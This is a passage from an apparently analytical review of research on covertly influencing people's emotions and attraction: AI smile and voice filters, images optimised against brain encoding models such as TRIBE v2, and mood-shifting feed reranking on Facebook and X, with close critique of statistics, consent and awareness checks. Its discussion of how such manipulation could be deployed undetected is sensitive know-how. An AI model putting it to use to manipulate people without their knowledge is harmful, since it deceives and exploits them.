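Men's voices changed too. Formants are resonances of the vocal tract that shift as a speaker's mouth moves. When a man spoke to a woman whose smile had been raised, his first formant was about 46 hertz higher, and his third about 43 hertz higher, than when he spoke to a woman whose smile had been lowered. The rise in men's second formant was not statistically significant, and their pitch did not change. Women's voices did not detectably change.

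Ratings of how much the partner smiled did not differ significantly between conditions either, although people's impressions of the date did shift. A computer analysis of the videos confirmed that the software had changed the smiles.

Publicity for the experiment obscured some of these results. The University of Glasgow's *AI facial filters have the ability to change who we find attractive* (2024) called the effect "so powerful" that it changed people's desire to mirror each other's expressions, but didn't mention that synchrony was highest when both smiles were reduced. Science News's *Smiles tweaked by AI can boost attraction, a speed-dating study shows* said that "timing was everything", but the software changed the overall level of smiling, not its timing.

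### Whether anyone noticed

After the last date, the researchers checked in three steps whether participants had noticed the alterations. They first asked participants to compare the picture and sound with those of services such as Skype. They then asked whether the video link had affected the two people's impressions of each other. Finally, they told participants that software had increased or reduced some partners' smiles, and asked how likely it was that this had happened in their own conversations. The answer scale ran from certain that it had to certain that it had not, with "I don't know" in the middle. Participants could comment at every step. From these comments and transcripts of all the conversations, the researchers concluded that nobody had been consciously aware of the alterations.

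This conclusion relies on participants' memory, since they answered after several dates with different people. In the last question, participants also read that the alteration was "not easy to detect", which may have encouraged people with a vague suspicion to choose the middle of the scale. The software altered every date, so the researchers could not compare participants' suspicions with suspicions about unaltered dates.

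The smile ratings partly make up for this, because participants gave them straight after each date and were rating the exact feature that the software had changed. But a non-significant difference among 31 people could hide modest awareness, as happened in the small experiments that Shanks discussed. His other warning, about selecting "unaware" participants afterwards, does not apply because the researchers did not select people by their answers to the awareness check.

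### How much weight the result can bear

Each of the four combinations occurred in only about 15 dates, so a few unusually good conversations could have shifted an average. The small sample probably also inflated the reported effect sizes. Four combinations make six possible pairs, and the researchers allowed for this by requiring a p-value below 0.008 for each comparison instead of the usual 0.05. With 31 people, a difference has to reach about half a standard deviation to pass that threshold:

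d ≈ t / √n ≈ 2.85 / √31 ≈ 0.51

If the true effect were 0.3, only samples that happened to exaggerate it would give a significant result. The effects on attraction (p = 0.001) and conversation quality (p = 0.0001) are the firmest because their overall tests were so clear. The changes in men's voices are much less certain because their p-values were just under 0.05 and the researchers tested several voice measures.

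The study also had no dates with unaltered smiles for comparison. It shows that attraction was higher when both smiles were raised than when they were mismatched, but not whether raising both increased attraction or mismatching them reduced it. This matters for misuse because the technique could make strangers like each other in the first case, but could only put them off in the second.

The speed-dating study also measured ratings given minutes after meeting, which required no sacrifice from participants. Two other experiments measured behaviour, though neither tested an alteration as subtle as this one. *Artificial Intelligence can facilitate selfish decisions* (Köbis, Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues, 2023) found that people acted more selfishly towards others whose images a filter had visibly blurred. In *Real-time Facial Communication Restores Cooperation After Defection in Social Dilemmas*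 (Oudah and Wooders, 2026), people played a repeated game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better by cooperating. Seeing the other player's facial expressions live helped restore cooperation after a betrayal. Altered expressions might therefore matter in negotiations, but the experiment compared seeing expressions with not seeing them and did not secretly change them. Science News reported that the speed-dating researchers wanted to alter gender, gaze and age next, and to study settings such as job interviews.

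### Faces blended with the viewer's own

Researchers altered faces to influence people well before live video made it possible to do so during a conversation. In *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008) started from the finding that people are drawn to those who resemble them. They used morphing software, which averages the shapes and colours of two faces in a chosen proportion, to blend political candidates' faces with those of individual voters. They report making such images for more than 1,000 voters across the United States, in three studies over three years and separate elections. They compared the influence of facial similarity with that of party, policy positions, gender and familiarity, and concluded that voters base their decisions partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections.

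A blended face has to be made separately for each viewer, while the same smile filter can work on anyone. Blending also changes a candidate's apparent looks, whereas the speed-dating software changed a person's apparent emotions. Both can mislead even a viewer who inspects the face closely, because nothing in the picture has to look wrong.

### Speakers who heard their own voice altered

Hearing their own voice altered can affect how people feel. In *Covert digital manipulation of vocal emotion alter speakers' emotional states* (2016), Aucouturier, Johansson and colleagues used software they had built to make people's voices sound happier, sadder or more afraid while they spoke. According to Science Friday's *The Emotive Power of Voice*, about 100 participants answered questions about their emotions before and after they read a short story aloud, hearing themselves through headphones. The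 experimenters did not tell them that the questionnaire and the reading belonged to the same experiment, which made its purpose harder to guess. Participants' emotions moved in the direction of the voice they heard, both in their own ratings and in skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The skin measurements make it less likely that participants were just giving the answers they thought the experimenters wanted.

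Only 14 per cent of people in the 2016 experiment noticed the alteration, according to *Vocal signals only impact speakers' own emotions when they are self-attributed* (Goupil, Johansson and colleagues, 2021). For that paper, a team that included three of the 2016 researchers ran a new experiment and deliberately made the change easier to notice. In 2016, the software had very slowly altered each person's voice in one direction. In the new experiment, the voice switched between happy, sad and normal every four tasks, and each change reached full strength in two and a half seconds. Seventeen of 48 people (35 per cent) noticed, though only two of them said that the experimenters had intentionally manipulated their voice.

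The changes were small. The happy setting raised the pitch by 50 cents, which is half a semitone, and the sad setting lowered it by 70. A voice at 200 hertz would rise to about 206 or fall to about 192. The software also made the happy voice brighter and the sad one duller. Participants read aloud 36 short scenarios, such as receiving good or bad news, and talked about how they would feel. They then rated how positive and how aroused they would be, and how confident they were in their answer.

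Among the 31 people who did not notice, the happy voice made the imagined feelings somewhat more positive than the normal voice did (d = 0.51). The sad voice did not make them more negative, but it lowered people's confidence in their answers (d = 0.37). Neither effect was significant among those who noticed. The two groups differed significantly in positive feeling, which supports the researchers' claim that detection removes the effect, but not in confidence, so the claim is weaker there. The happy and sad voices both made people rate themselves as more aroused, whether or not they had noticed.

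Half of the people who reported nothing still seemed to react to the change by shifting their natural pitch, usually in the opposite direction, as speakers often do when they hear an error in their own voice. When these people corrected for the happy voice, it did not make their ratings more positive, though the statistical evidence for that difference was borderline (p = 0.047).

Goupil and colleagues divided their participants by awareness afterwards, the practice Shanks criticised. But misclassification would probably weaken their result, because any "unaware" people who had in fact noticed would be expected to show less of the effect. The harder problem is that participants were not randomly assigned to notice. Those who noticed may have had a better ear for pitch or been more sceptical of the experiment.

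In *Speaking to a common tune*, pairs of people took turns reading aloud while software shifted the pitch of the voice each heard from the other. In the debriefing, none said they had noticed that their partner's voice was artificial, and none suspected that their own voice had been changed for their partner.

### Who controls the call

Anyone misusing these techniques needs control of the picture or sound at some point between one person and the other. A calling platform is best placed to do this, because both people's video passes through its software. It could alter both faces at once, as the speed-dating experiment did, and decide which pairs of callers to match. Arias-Sarah and colleagues describe hidden control by a third party as the "most dystopic scenario" for such filters. Equipment is not a serious obstacle, because DuckSoup is free and open source and can handle dozens of callers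 at once on a powerful server. End-to-end encryption would prevent a company's server from altering the video, but the calling app could still alter it on the user's device.

The maker of a face filter controls the picture before it leaves the user's device. Someone who turns on a filter to smooth their skin has agreed to look different, but might not realise that it also raises their smile. Most calling apps show users their own picture, so a hidden smile filter would have to leave the smile in that view unchanged. Participants in the speed-dating experiment could not see their own picture.

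The other caller can alter only the face and voice that they send. During the pandemic lockdowns, Vice's *This open source program deepfakes you during Zoom meetings in real time* described Avatarify, free software that gave callers another person's face. It needed a gaming computer and some programming knowledge, and the result was clearly fake. Raising one's own smile slightly is a far smaller change. A salesperson who did so might make customers feel more liked, but the speed-dating experiment never paired a raised smile with an unaltered one, and it did not test whether feeling liked leads anyone to buy. (Fraudsters who clone a voice are doing something else, since they pretend to be another person.)

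An employer that runs the phone line could also use such software on its own staff or customers. Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier (2022), in *The shallow of your smile*, wrote 12 short scenarios to test which uses of voice alteration people would accept. In one, software protects call-centre workers by making angry customers sound less angry. In others, a waiter sounds more cheerful to earn bigger tips, and a politician uses the same kind of alteration to win followers. Some scenarios were medical, such as helping a patient with depression sound more enthusiastic to close friends and family.

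Blending a face requires a picture of the person it is meant to influence, which a video call supplies automatically. Changing someone's mood through their own voice would be harder on an ordinary call, because callers do not usually hear themselves played back. Goupil and colleagues had to use closed headphones so that participants would hear less of their natural voices.

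## Images and videos designed against models of the brain

The speed-dating researchers changed a smile and then measured how people reacted. Some neuroscientists instead start with a reaction in the brain and have a computer search for a picture that produces it. The search usually relies on an encoding model, which predicts the brain activity that a given image, sound or text will evoke. The computer can test thousands of pictures on such a model without putting anyone in a scanner. If the method worked well enough for emotions, it could produce the kind of superstimulus that Sohl-Dickstein feared.

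### How the search works

To build an encoding model, researchers record people's brain activity while they look at pictures or watch films. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow and oxygen, locates activity to within a few millimetres but lags several seconds behind it. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to detect changes within milliseconds, but it shows only roughly where they come from. Researchers then usually take a neural network that already recognises images and train an added stage to turn its internal numbers into predicted brain responses.

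Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MindPilot*, write the search for the best picture as

u* = argmax_u sim( f(g(u)), y_target )

Here u is a candidate picture and g(u) is the brain's response to it, either recorded or predicted by a model. The function f extracts features from that response, such as the strength of its different rhythms, and y_target is the same set of features taken from the response the researchers want. "Argmax" means the picture that gives the highest similarity, which is u*.

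The similarity measure, sim, compares the pattern of two lists of numbers, regardless of their overall size. If the response has features (3, 4) and the target is (4, 3), the similarity is (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. A response of (6, 8) would also score 0.96, although it is twice as strong.

Like the method for making adversarial perturbations, this search repeatedly changes a picture to raise a score, but the picture can change completely, so there is no original for the viewer to mistake it for. The search can also go wrong by finding pictures for which the encoding model predicts a high response but which do little to a real brain. The only convincing test is therefore to show the pictures to someone and measure the brain's response.

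### Monkey neurons that chose their own pictures

Two experiments on monkeys established the approach in 2019. In *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a neural network as a model of V4, an area midway through the brain's visual system. With it they computed pictures that pushed the activity of chosen recording sites beyond naturally occurring levels. They also gained some independent control over whole groups of sites, including sites that respond to overlapping parts of the scene.

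In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) scored images by the neurons' own firing, without an encoding model. They first showed a monkey 40 grey textures, each for a tenth of a second. An image generator then made the next 40, keeping the ten that had produced the most firing and mixing and mutating the rest. They repeated this for up to 250 generations over one to three hours.

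In 45 of 46 experiments on six monkeys, the response to the synthetic pictures changed significantly, almost always increasing. Each site's strongest response to a synthetic picture differed significantly from its strongest response to an ordinary reference image in 25 experiments, and the response to the synthetic picture was stronger in 24 of them. One site responded slightly more strongly to photographs of a person who looked after the animals every day in a protective mask and gown. The synthetic pictures evolved for that site somewhat resembled that person.

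These pictures were superstimuli for individual neurons or small clusters of neurons. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point, and neither experiment tested whether the pictures affected their mood or choices. According to Medical Xpress (2019), Bashivan's team wanted to extend its model towards the amygdala, which lies deep in the brain and helps process emotions. Bashivan hoped that a good model of the neurons involved in emotions or disorders could one day help treat conditions such as depression.

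### MindPilot and the EEG loop

Li and colleagues wanted to steer human brain activity without surgery. They built nine encoding models from existing EEG recordings of ten people looking at photographs of objects. For most models, the predictions correlated with the real recordings at about 0.33. Even a perfect model would fall well short of 1, because a person's EEG varies each time they see the same picture. The researchers' lower estimate of this limit, called the noise ceiling, was 0.39. The models therefore came close to what the recordings allowed, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in the signal. Predictions were best about a tenth of a second after a picture appeared, when the correlation reached about 0.6.

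MindPilot can search a fixed collection of 600 photographs for one that evokes the target response:

1. It draws a few pictures and scores how closely each predicted response matches the target.
2. It raises the scores of the best pictures and, to a smaller extent, of other pictures that resemble them.
3. It converts the scores into probabilities and draws again, so that promising pictures come up more often.

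It can also make new pictures by mixing the numerical descriptions of two high-scoring ones and passing the result to a diffusion model, the type of image generator behind many text-to-image tools. The gradient of a brain's response can't be computed directly, so a simpler statistical model fitted to the scores so far estimates which changes would raise them.

In simulations, pictures guided by predicted EEG came to resemble the target picture, scoring 0.71 on a measure of image similarity, against 0.57 for random guidance. The match between the brain responses improved much less, from 0.524 to 0.546, and was almost the same (0.544) when the search used the target picture itself. The EEG features therefore barely separated a good match from a random picture, so they can give a search little guidance.

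Ten people took part in the human tests. In the first task, each person spent a minute memorising a target picture, then looked at other pictures for five seconds each. Their EEG, recorded live, determined which pictures came next. They also rated how similar each picture was to the target, and these ratings rose over ten rounds. The researchers excluded four of the ten people from the analysis comparing EEG scores with ratings, citing poor recordings, but documented no numerical threshold for exclusion. The task showed that EEG could help find a picture resembling one the person already had in mind. The researchers did not try to change what the person felt or wanted in this task.

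The emotion task did aim to change feelings, but the system chose the next pictures using people's ratings, not EEG. People looked at each picture for two seconds and rated how it made them feel, from 0 (sad or unpleasant) to 1 (happy or pleasant). The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. The starting pool held 127 pictures, most of them from standard collections that psychologists use to evoke emotions.

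The closed loop worked, but it resembled an ordinary recommendation system that shows people more of what they say they like. Participants knew they were rating their feelings, and Li and colleagues describe no comparison with a series of randomly chosen pictures. Ratings of pleasant pictures also don't measure mood after the session. The result offers no evidence that reading someone's brain activity makes it easier to change their emotions.

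### Pictures aimed at the amygdala

Several groups have focused on the amygdala. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes a search for pictures that would strongly activate encoding models of the amygdala and four of its subregions. This part of the work used only models, so it could not show how a person would respond.

NeuroGen, a system from a group at Cornell, joined an image generator to an encoding model and tried 100 pictures from each of 1,000 categories before refining the most promising kinds. The group later tested pictures on people, and Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) reported in *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* that pictures chosen or made this way changed measured brain responses.

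*NeuroVolve* (Chen, Jamison and colleagues, 2025) describes the group's newer system, which uses encoding models of eight people who each looked at 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a powerful fMRI scanner. The system starts with a photograph, adjusts a numerical description of it until the predicted activity in a chosen brain region is as high or as low as possible, and uses a diffusion model to turn the result into a picture. It can also raise predicted activity in one region while lowering it in another. When it raised a region that responds to faces and lowered one that responds to places, it produced faces on plain backgrounds. The group checks the finished pictures with a separate encoding model that the search never uses, which reduces the risk of exploiting one model's mistakes.

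For the amygdala, the researchers averaged the predictions for all eight people and prepared five sets of 65 pictures. They then scanned seven new volunteers and excluded one who moved too much. The other six saw every picture twice, for two seconds each time, and pressed a button whenever a picture repeated, which kept them alert.

| Set of pictures | Typical content | Measured amygdala response |
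|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a predicted response near zero | Mixed | Baseline for comparison |
| Photographs with the highest predicted response | Faces showing emotion | Higher than baseline |
| Photographs with the lowest predicted response | Outdoor transport scenes | Lower than baseline |
| Generated to raise the response | Faces with strong expressions, smiles and visible teeth | Higher than baseline, but no higher than the best photographs |
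| Generated to lower the response | Buildings and vehicles, no people | No significant difference from baseline (p = 0.088) |

The system made each generated picture from one of the baseline photographs, so it turned neutral pictures into ones that activated the amygdala more. This is the best evidence so far that a picture designed against a model can affect an emotion-related region in people who had no part in building the model. The main analysis averaged the six volunteers' responses and tested whether the result held across pictures, so it is stronger evidence that other pictures of this kind would work than that other people would respond the same way.

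NeuroVolve offered no advantage here to someone hoping to stir emotions, because existing photographs of expressive faces worked just as well. Chen and colleagues suggest that models fitted to a single person might do better. The researchers also did not ask the volunteers how they felt. The amygdala responds to smiles as well as to threats, so a stronger response does not show that someone was frightened or happy, or felt anything unusual.

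### TRIBE v2, Meta's model of the average brain

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, built the largest of these models. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) introduced the model, TRIBE v2, which predicts fMRI responses to video, sound and text. Three existing AI models process the pictures, the soundtrack and the words. Another network combines their outputs and predicts activity across the brain for each second of the clip.

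The project drew on 1,117.7 hours of fMRI from 720 people. The researchers trained the model on 451.6 hours from 25 people who had spent a long time in the scanner, and tested how well it generalised to the other 695. The Decoder's *Meta's new AI model predicts how your brain reacts* wrongly described all 720 as training data.

TRIBE v2 is good at predicting a group's average brain response. In its best test, on 176 people watching film clips, its predictions correlated with the group average at nearly 0.4. This was twice the correlation for the median person's own scan, because a single scan is so noisy. The model also reproduced the results of classic experiments, with responses to faces, places, bodies and written characters appearing in the expected regions. Its accuracy rose steadily with more training data and had not levelled off.

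The model's accuracy was two to three times lower in structures below the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), including the amygdala, than in the cortex itself. A more basic limit, according to d'Ascoli and colleagues, is that the model represents the brain as a passive observer and does not predict behaviour.

In November 2026, *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) reported other gaps. Jakub Strawa paid for the computing himself and recorded his predictions before giving TRIBE v2 the stimuli that neuroscientists use to map the senses. In a real brain, things on the left of a scene mainly activate the right visual cortex, and the reverse. TRIBE v2 showed almost no such difference (d = 0.05). The same analysis gave d = 2.73 on a stand-in model with the normal pattern built in, so it would have detected the pattern in TRIBE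 v2 if it had been there.

Neighbouring parts of the auditory cortex normally prefer different pitches, and TRIBE v2 lacked this arrangement as well. It did much better with movement. Of the 1 per cent of points on the cortex that responded most to moving dots, 22 per cent lay in the brain's motion area, which covers only 0.42 per cent of the cortex.

Strawa attributes the visual failure to the model's design, which averages the video features over the whole frame before predicting a response. An advertiser could therefore use TRIBE v2 to compare an advert with a face to one without, but could not rely on it to decide whether the face should go on the left or the right.

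### Tools that score advertisements

Meta presented TRIBE v2 as a tool for neuroscience, but marketers quickly took an interest. Within about a week of the launch, The Keyword, a site that covers marketing, wrote that the model might let advertisers evaluate adverts before anyone saw them. Meta had published the code and the trained model, so other people could build products with them.

*Ad Brain Scorer* takes a video, audio or still-image advert and returns seven scores, including emotional engagement, memory encoding, and reward and motivation. It groups the predicted activity by brain region, compares each group with the overall average, and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. *TRIBE v2 — Creative Neural Scoring* lists a cost of about six cents per advert and shows an example that scored 27.1 out of 100. NeuroPeer is presented as able to predict how brains will respond to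 content "without a single participant".

Social media posts made bolder promises, including one quoted in Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* that offered to reveal whether the audience's brain would ignore a video "in 0.3 seconds". But TRIBE v2 makes only one prediction per second, and the signal it relies on takes several seconds to develop.

These products are evidence that people want to optimise content against a model of the brain, but not that doing so works. Their scores depend on inferring feelings from predicted activity in particular brain regions, which is doubtful. *Ad Brain Scorer*, for example, counts predicted activity in the insula towards emotional engagement, but the insula is active in many other situations, including physical pain. The site itself describes its scores as "computational predictions, not actual brain measurements".

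Adverts that are still images pose another problem. *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation* (2026) turned photographs into motionless three-second videos so that TRIBE v2 could process them, but describes such clips as far from anything in the model's training data. Selling such scores also faces a legal obstacle, since The Rundown AI's *TRIBE v2 at a glance* lists a licence that allows only non-commercial use.

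### Predicted brain activity and replayed videos

If predicted brain activity captured how engaging a video is, it should help forecast which moments people watch again. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay*, tested this on 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy, science and cookery. YouTube displays a "most replayed" graph for popular videos, which records how often viewers return to each part. The researchers ran the first 60 seconds of each video through TRIBE v2 and reduced its prediction to a single number per second:

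e(t) = √( (1/V) × Σ P(t,v)² )

P(t,v) is the predicted activity at point v on the cortex at second t, and V is the number of points, 20,484. The number e(t) is large when the model predicts a strong response to the video, whichever regions of the cortex respond.

This curve and the replay graph could match without any connection between particular moments, because people often replay the opening of a video and predicted activity often declines as a clip goes on. For each video, the researchers therefore fitted a smooth trend over time to each curve, subtracted it, and correlated what remained.

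The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so it was not distinguishable from zero. Soundtrack loudness had a similar correlation, at 0.040, and the amount of movement on screen had a correlation of −0.061. Looking at separate brain networks, or at cortical areas that earlier research had linked to value and reward, did not improve the result.

Sahu and Pandey checked whether a weak test could explain their null result. The replay graphs were reliable enough that a perfect predictor could have reached a correlation of about 0.9. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about three times as likely if there was no effect as under a broad range of possible effects. The results ruled out correlations above about 0.14 but not those below 0.1.

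They also came close to a false positive. They trained a statistical model to predict replays from the whole pattern of cortical activity, and it reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos left out of training. But a control that used only the average replay curve of the other videos, without the brain predictions, also reached 0.47. The trained model had learned the typical shape of a replay graph. With a more flexible correction for time, its correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well (0.15). A company selling engagement forecasts could easily mistake the 0.47 for a success.

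The test has important limits. The released version of TRIBE v2 covers only the surface of the cortex and omits the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deeper in the brain. Earlier studies reviewed by Sahu and Pandey found that measured activity in this and related regions could help forecast which songs or crowdfunding projects would succeed. The researchers analysed only the first minute of each video. All the videos were already popular, which weakens a further finding that predicted activity was unrelated to views and likes. People may also replay a moment because they missed a word rather than because it moved them.

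Real brain activity could still be related to replaying despite the null result. Suppose a group's measured activity correlated with replays at 0.3, and TRIBE v2's predictions correlated with that activity at 0.4. If the predictions were related to replays only through the measured activity, their expected correlation with replays would be 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. This experiment could not rule out a correlation that small, though it would be of little use to an advertiser.

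Even a positive result would not have shown that the brain model added anything. *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior* (2026), which tested whether TRIBE v2 helps predict how memorable a video is, points out that the model's output depends entirely on the video. Features taken directly from the video already predict memorability well, so a brain-based score has to predict the outcome better than they do, not just correlate with it.

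### From an average response to one person's feelings

TRIBE v2 predicts the average response, so it discards much of what distinguishes one person from another. Sahu and Pandey suggest that this averaging makes the model accurate for a typical brain but removes the variation needed to predict behaviour. To test this, they trained separate models for four people, but these did not predict replays either.

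Individual differences can be quite specific. Chen and colleagues looked for the pictures that would most strongly activate the face region in each of eight participants. Young children featured prominently in the pictures for two participants, and groups of adults interacting did for another. Tailoring pictures this closely took thousands of photographs and many hours in a scanner. TRIBE v2 can adapt to a new person with at most an hour of their fMRI data. That is far less, but still more than an advertiser or a social network could collect from its users. Wearable sensors are easier to use but record much cruder signals.

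Even an accurate prediction of a person's brain activity would not show what they feel or what they do about it. None of these experiments tested whether a picture or video designed against a brain model changed anyone's mood, beliefs, purchases or viewing habits. They also did not need awareness checks like those in the smile experiment, because participants knew their reactions were being studied and nothing was secretly altered. If such a picture worked in an advert, it would influence viewers without their recognising it, because they would see the picture but have no way of knowing that someone had chosen it for its predicted effect on the brain.

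Someone who wanted to misuse TRIBE v2 could download it today and generate adverts to maximise any score it produces. Sahu and Pandey acknowledge that a reliable predictor of engagement could serve "attention-optimized and manipulative media", and consider their negative result mildly reassuring for this method. A large platform has little reason to wait for a better method, because it can already see which moments people replay, which adverts they click and when they leave, and adjust what it shows them. Those records measure each user's behaviour directly, without brain scans.

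## Social media feeds adjusted to change users' mood

Social networks decide which posts each user sees first, usually with software that predicts what the user will respond to. A network can influence people's emotions by changing that order, without altering any posts. Users cannot tell which posts the software held back or moved down, so the change goes unnoticed. Facebook tested this on its own users in 2012. Outside researchers have since found ways to do it on X, formerly Twitter, using language models.

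### Facebook's experiment

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) asked whether people's emotions follow those of their friends. Kramer worked at Facebook, and the other two were at Cornell University. From 11 to 18 January 2012, they changed the News Feeds of 689,003 people who used the site in English.

Software counted a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words, and as negative if it contained at least one from a list of negative words. One group of users saw fewer of their friends' positive posts, and another saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the targeted type had a 10 to 90 per cent chance, depending on the user's ID number, of being left out whenever the user loaded the feed. An omitted post could still appear at the next visit, and it stayed on the friend's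 own page.

Losing posts might affect people regardless of their content, so each group had a control group whose feeds lost a similar share of posts at random. For example, 46.8 per cent of posts contained positive words, so if a user was missing a tenth of those, the matching control user was missing 4.68 per cent of all posts, chosen at random.

The researchers then used the same word lists to calculate the percentages of positive and negative words in each user's own posts.

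| Friends' posts withheld | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

Users who saw fewer positive posts also wrote 3.3 per cent fewer words than their control group, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote 0.3 per cent fewer.

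The smallest effect size in the table, d = 0.001, looks like a mistake. For two equal groups with N people in total, d is about 2t/√N, where t is the difference divided by its standard error. The paper gives t = 2.71 for the rise in negative words, with about 310,000 people, so d should be about 0.01. The other three values fit the formula. The paper also gives p < 0.003 for the rise in positive words, but its t of 2.19 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03.

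### Why such a small effect was detectable

With a d of 0.02, a randomly picked control user would use a higher share of positive words than someone who had missed positive posts about 50.6 times in 100. As with the altered photographs, an effect invisible in one person can be clear across a large group, and here each group contained about 155,000 people who posted that week. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error of the difference between two such groups is

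√(1/155,000 + 1/155,000) ≈ 0.0036

An effect of 0.02 is 5.6 times this standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 155 people in each group, the standard error would be 0.11, and the same effect would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. An experimenter would need about 39,000 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

The four groups wrote 122 million words, or roughly 200 per person. A fall of 0.1 percentage points means one fewer positive word in every thousand, or one fewer for every five people. If 100 million people wrote as much and reacted in the same way, they would write about 20 million fewer positive words in a week. Kramer and colleagues similarly estimated that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day on Facebook in early 2013.

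Such totals do not show how much harm anyone suffered. A published average shift of 0.02 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by 0.02, which would hardly matter, or that one person in a hundred moved by 2, which might matter a great deal.

Effects may also spread beyond the people whose feeds change. Coviello, Sohn and colleagues (2014), in *Detecting Emotional Contagion in Massive Social Networks*, used rain as a natural experiment on millions of Facebook users. Rain changed the emotional content of people's posts and of their friends' posts in other cities where it was dry.

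### Objections to the experiment

Counting words is a poor way to measure mood. The method would treat "I am not happy" as a positive post because it contains the word "happy". It also measures what people write, which may differ from what they feel. Someone whose friends seem gloomy might think it tactless to post about a wonderful holiday, and so use fewer positive words without being any sadder.

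Kramer and colleagues defended the measure by noting that it correlates with people's own reports of well-being and with physiological measures. They also argued that users were not just copying their friends' words, because those who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positive words as well as fewer negative ones. But these crossover effects were the weakest in the experiment, and tact could also explain them.

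The paper describes people as catching emotions "without their awareness", but the experiment did not measure awareness. Nobody asked users whether their feed seemed different or how they felt.

The greatest controversy was over consent. The researchers argued that all users give informed consent by accepting Facebook's Data Use Policy when they join. They added that software had done the counting, so no researcher had read anyone's posts. Cornell's ethics board decided that the project fell outside its programme for protecting research participants because Facebook had conducted the experiment for internal purposes.

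In July 2014, the journal, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014). Editor-in-chief Inder Verma noted that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with people. He stood by the decision to publish the study, but was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and allowing participants to opt out. Users who accept a general policy do not learn from it that an experiment is under way, so they cannot opt out.

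Some later researchers avoided manipulating users by only observing them. Ferrara and Yang (2015), in *Measuring Emotional Contagion in Social Media*, examined what a random sample of Twitter users saw and wrote during one week. This method makes it harder to tell whether friends influence each other or have similar moods to begin with.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, November 2025) reports an experiment on X run with users' consent and without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed, which X's software selects, and sent it to the researchers' server. A language model there scored each political post on eight features, such as animosity towards the other party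 or support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server then reordered the feed and returned it about three seconds later.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed it. The first three days served as a baseline. For the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people, which cut the number they saw by 91 per cent. In a parallel experiment, it inserted about 11 extra hostile posts a day that matched the reader's politics. Each experiment had a control group with an unchanged feed.

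Participants rated their warmth towards the opposing party from 0 to 100, and their emotions on a similar scale, in short surveys placed among the posts. They rated their warmth again in a survey the day after the experiment. The table gives the differences from the control groups that Piccardi and colleagues reported in the 2024 preprint.

| Rating (0–100) | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
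|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards opponents, while using X | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Warmth towards opponents, the day after | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Anger, while using X | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, while using X | −3.7 | +4.4 |

All these differences were statistically significant, and the change in warmth was similar for both parties. The researchers describe the shift in warmth as comparable in size to the average rise in hostility between American partisans over about three years. Calmness and excitement did not change.

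The effect on emotions seems to have been short-lived. In the final survey, participants who had seen more or fewer hostile posts reported feeling anger and sadness about as often as the controls. However, they rated the whole previous week on a five-point scale, which may have missed changes that appeared in the in-feed surveys. Nobody measured warmth towards opponents after the first day, so how long that effect lasted is unknown.

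Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University's news site that users "can't notice anything in terms of the reranking". Asked whether the extension had affected their experience of X, 74 per cent of participants said they had noticed nothing, and others guessed at changes that the researchers had not made. The Facebook experiment had no such check, so this is a large improvement, but it still relies on participants' own reports rather than an objective test. Participants could also read the hostile posts and may well have known that these made them angry, but they did not notice that the researchers had changed how many they saw.

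In both experiments, some of the anger might have come from seeing more politics of any kind, because the control participants weren't shown mild political posts in place of the extra hostile ones that the other participants saw.

### Longer experiments on real feeds

Two large experiments published in 2026 lasted much longer. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternatives to the platforms' own ranking of Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Its 9,386 participants included a control group. One alternative promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts and moved insults and outrage down, and another added news from credible outlets. Taken together, the five narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points out of 100. They had no detectable effect on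 well-being, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

Months of changed ranking therefore had no larger effect than one week did on X. The comparison is rough, because the changes to the feeds differed and the extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones. Still, it provides no evidence that small shifts in a person's feelings add up over time.

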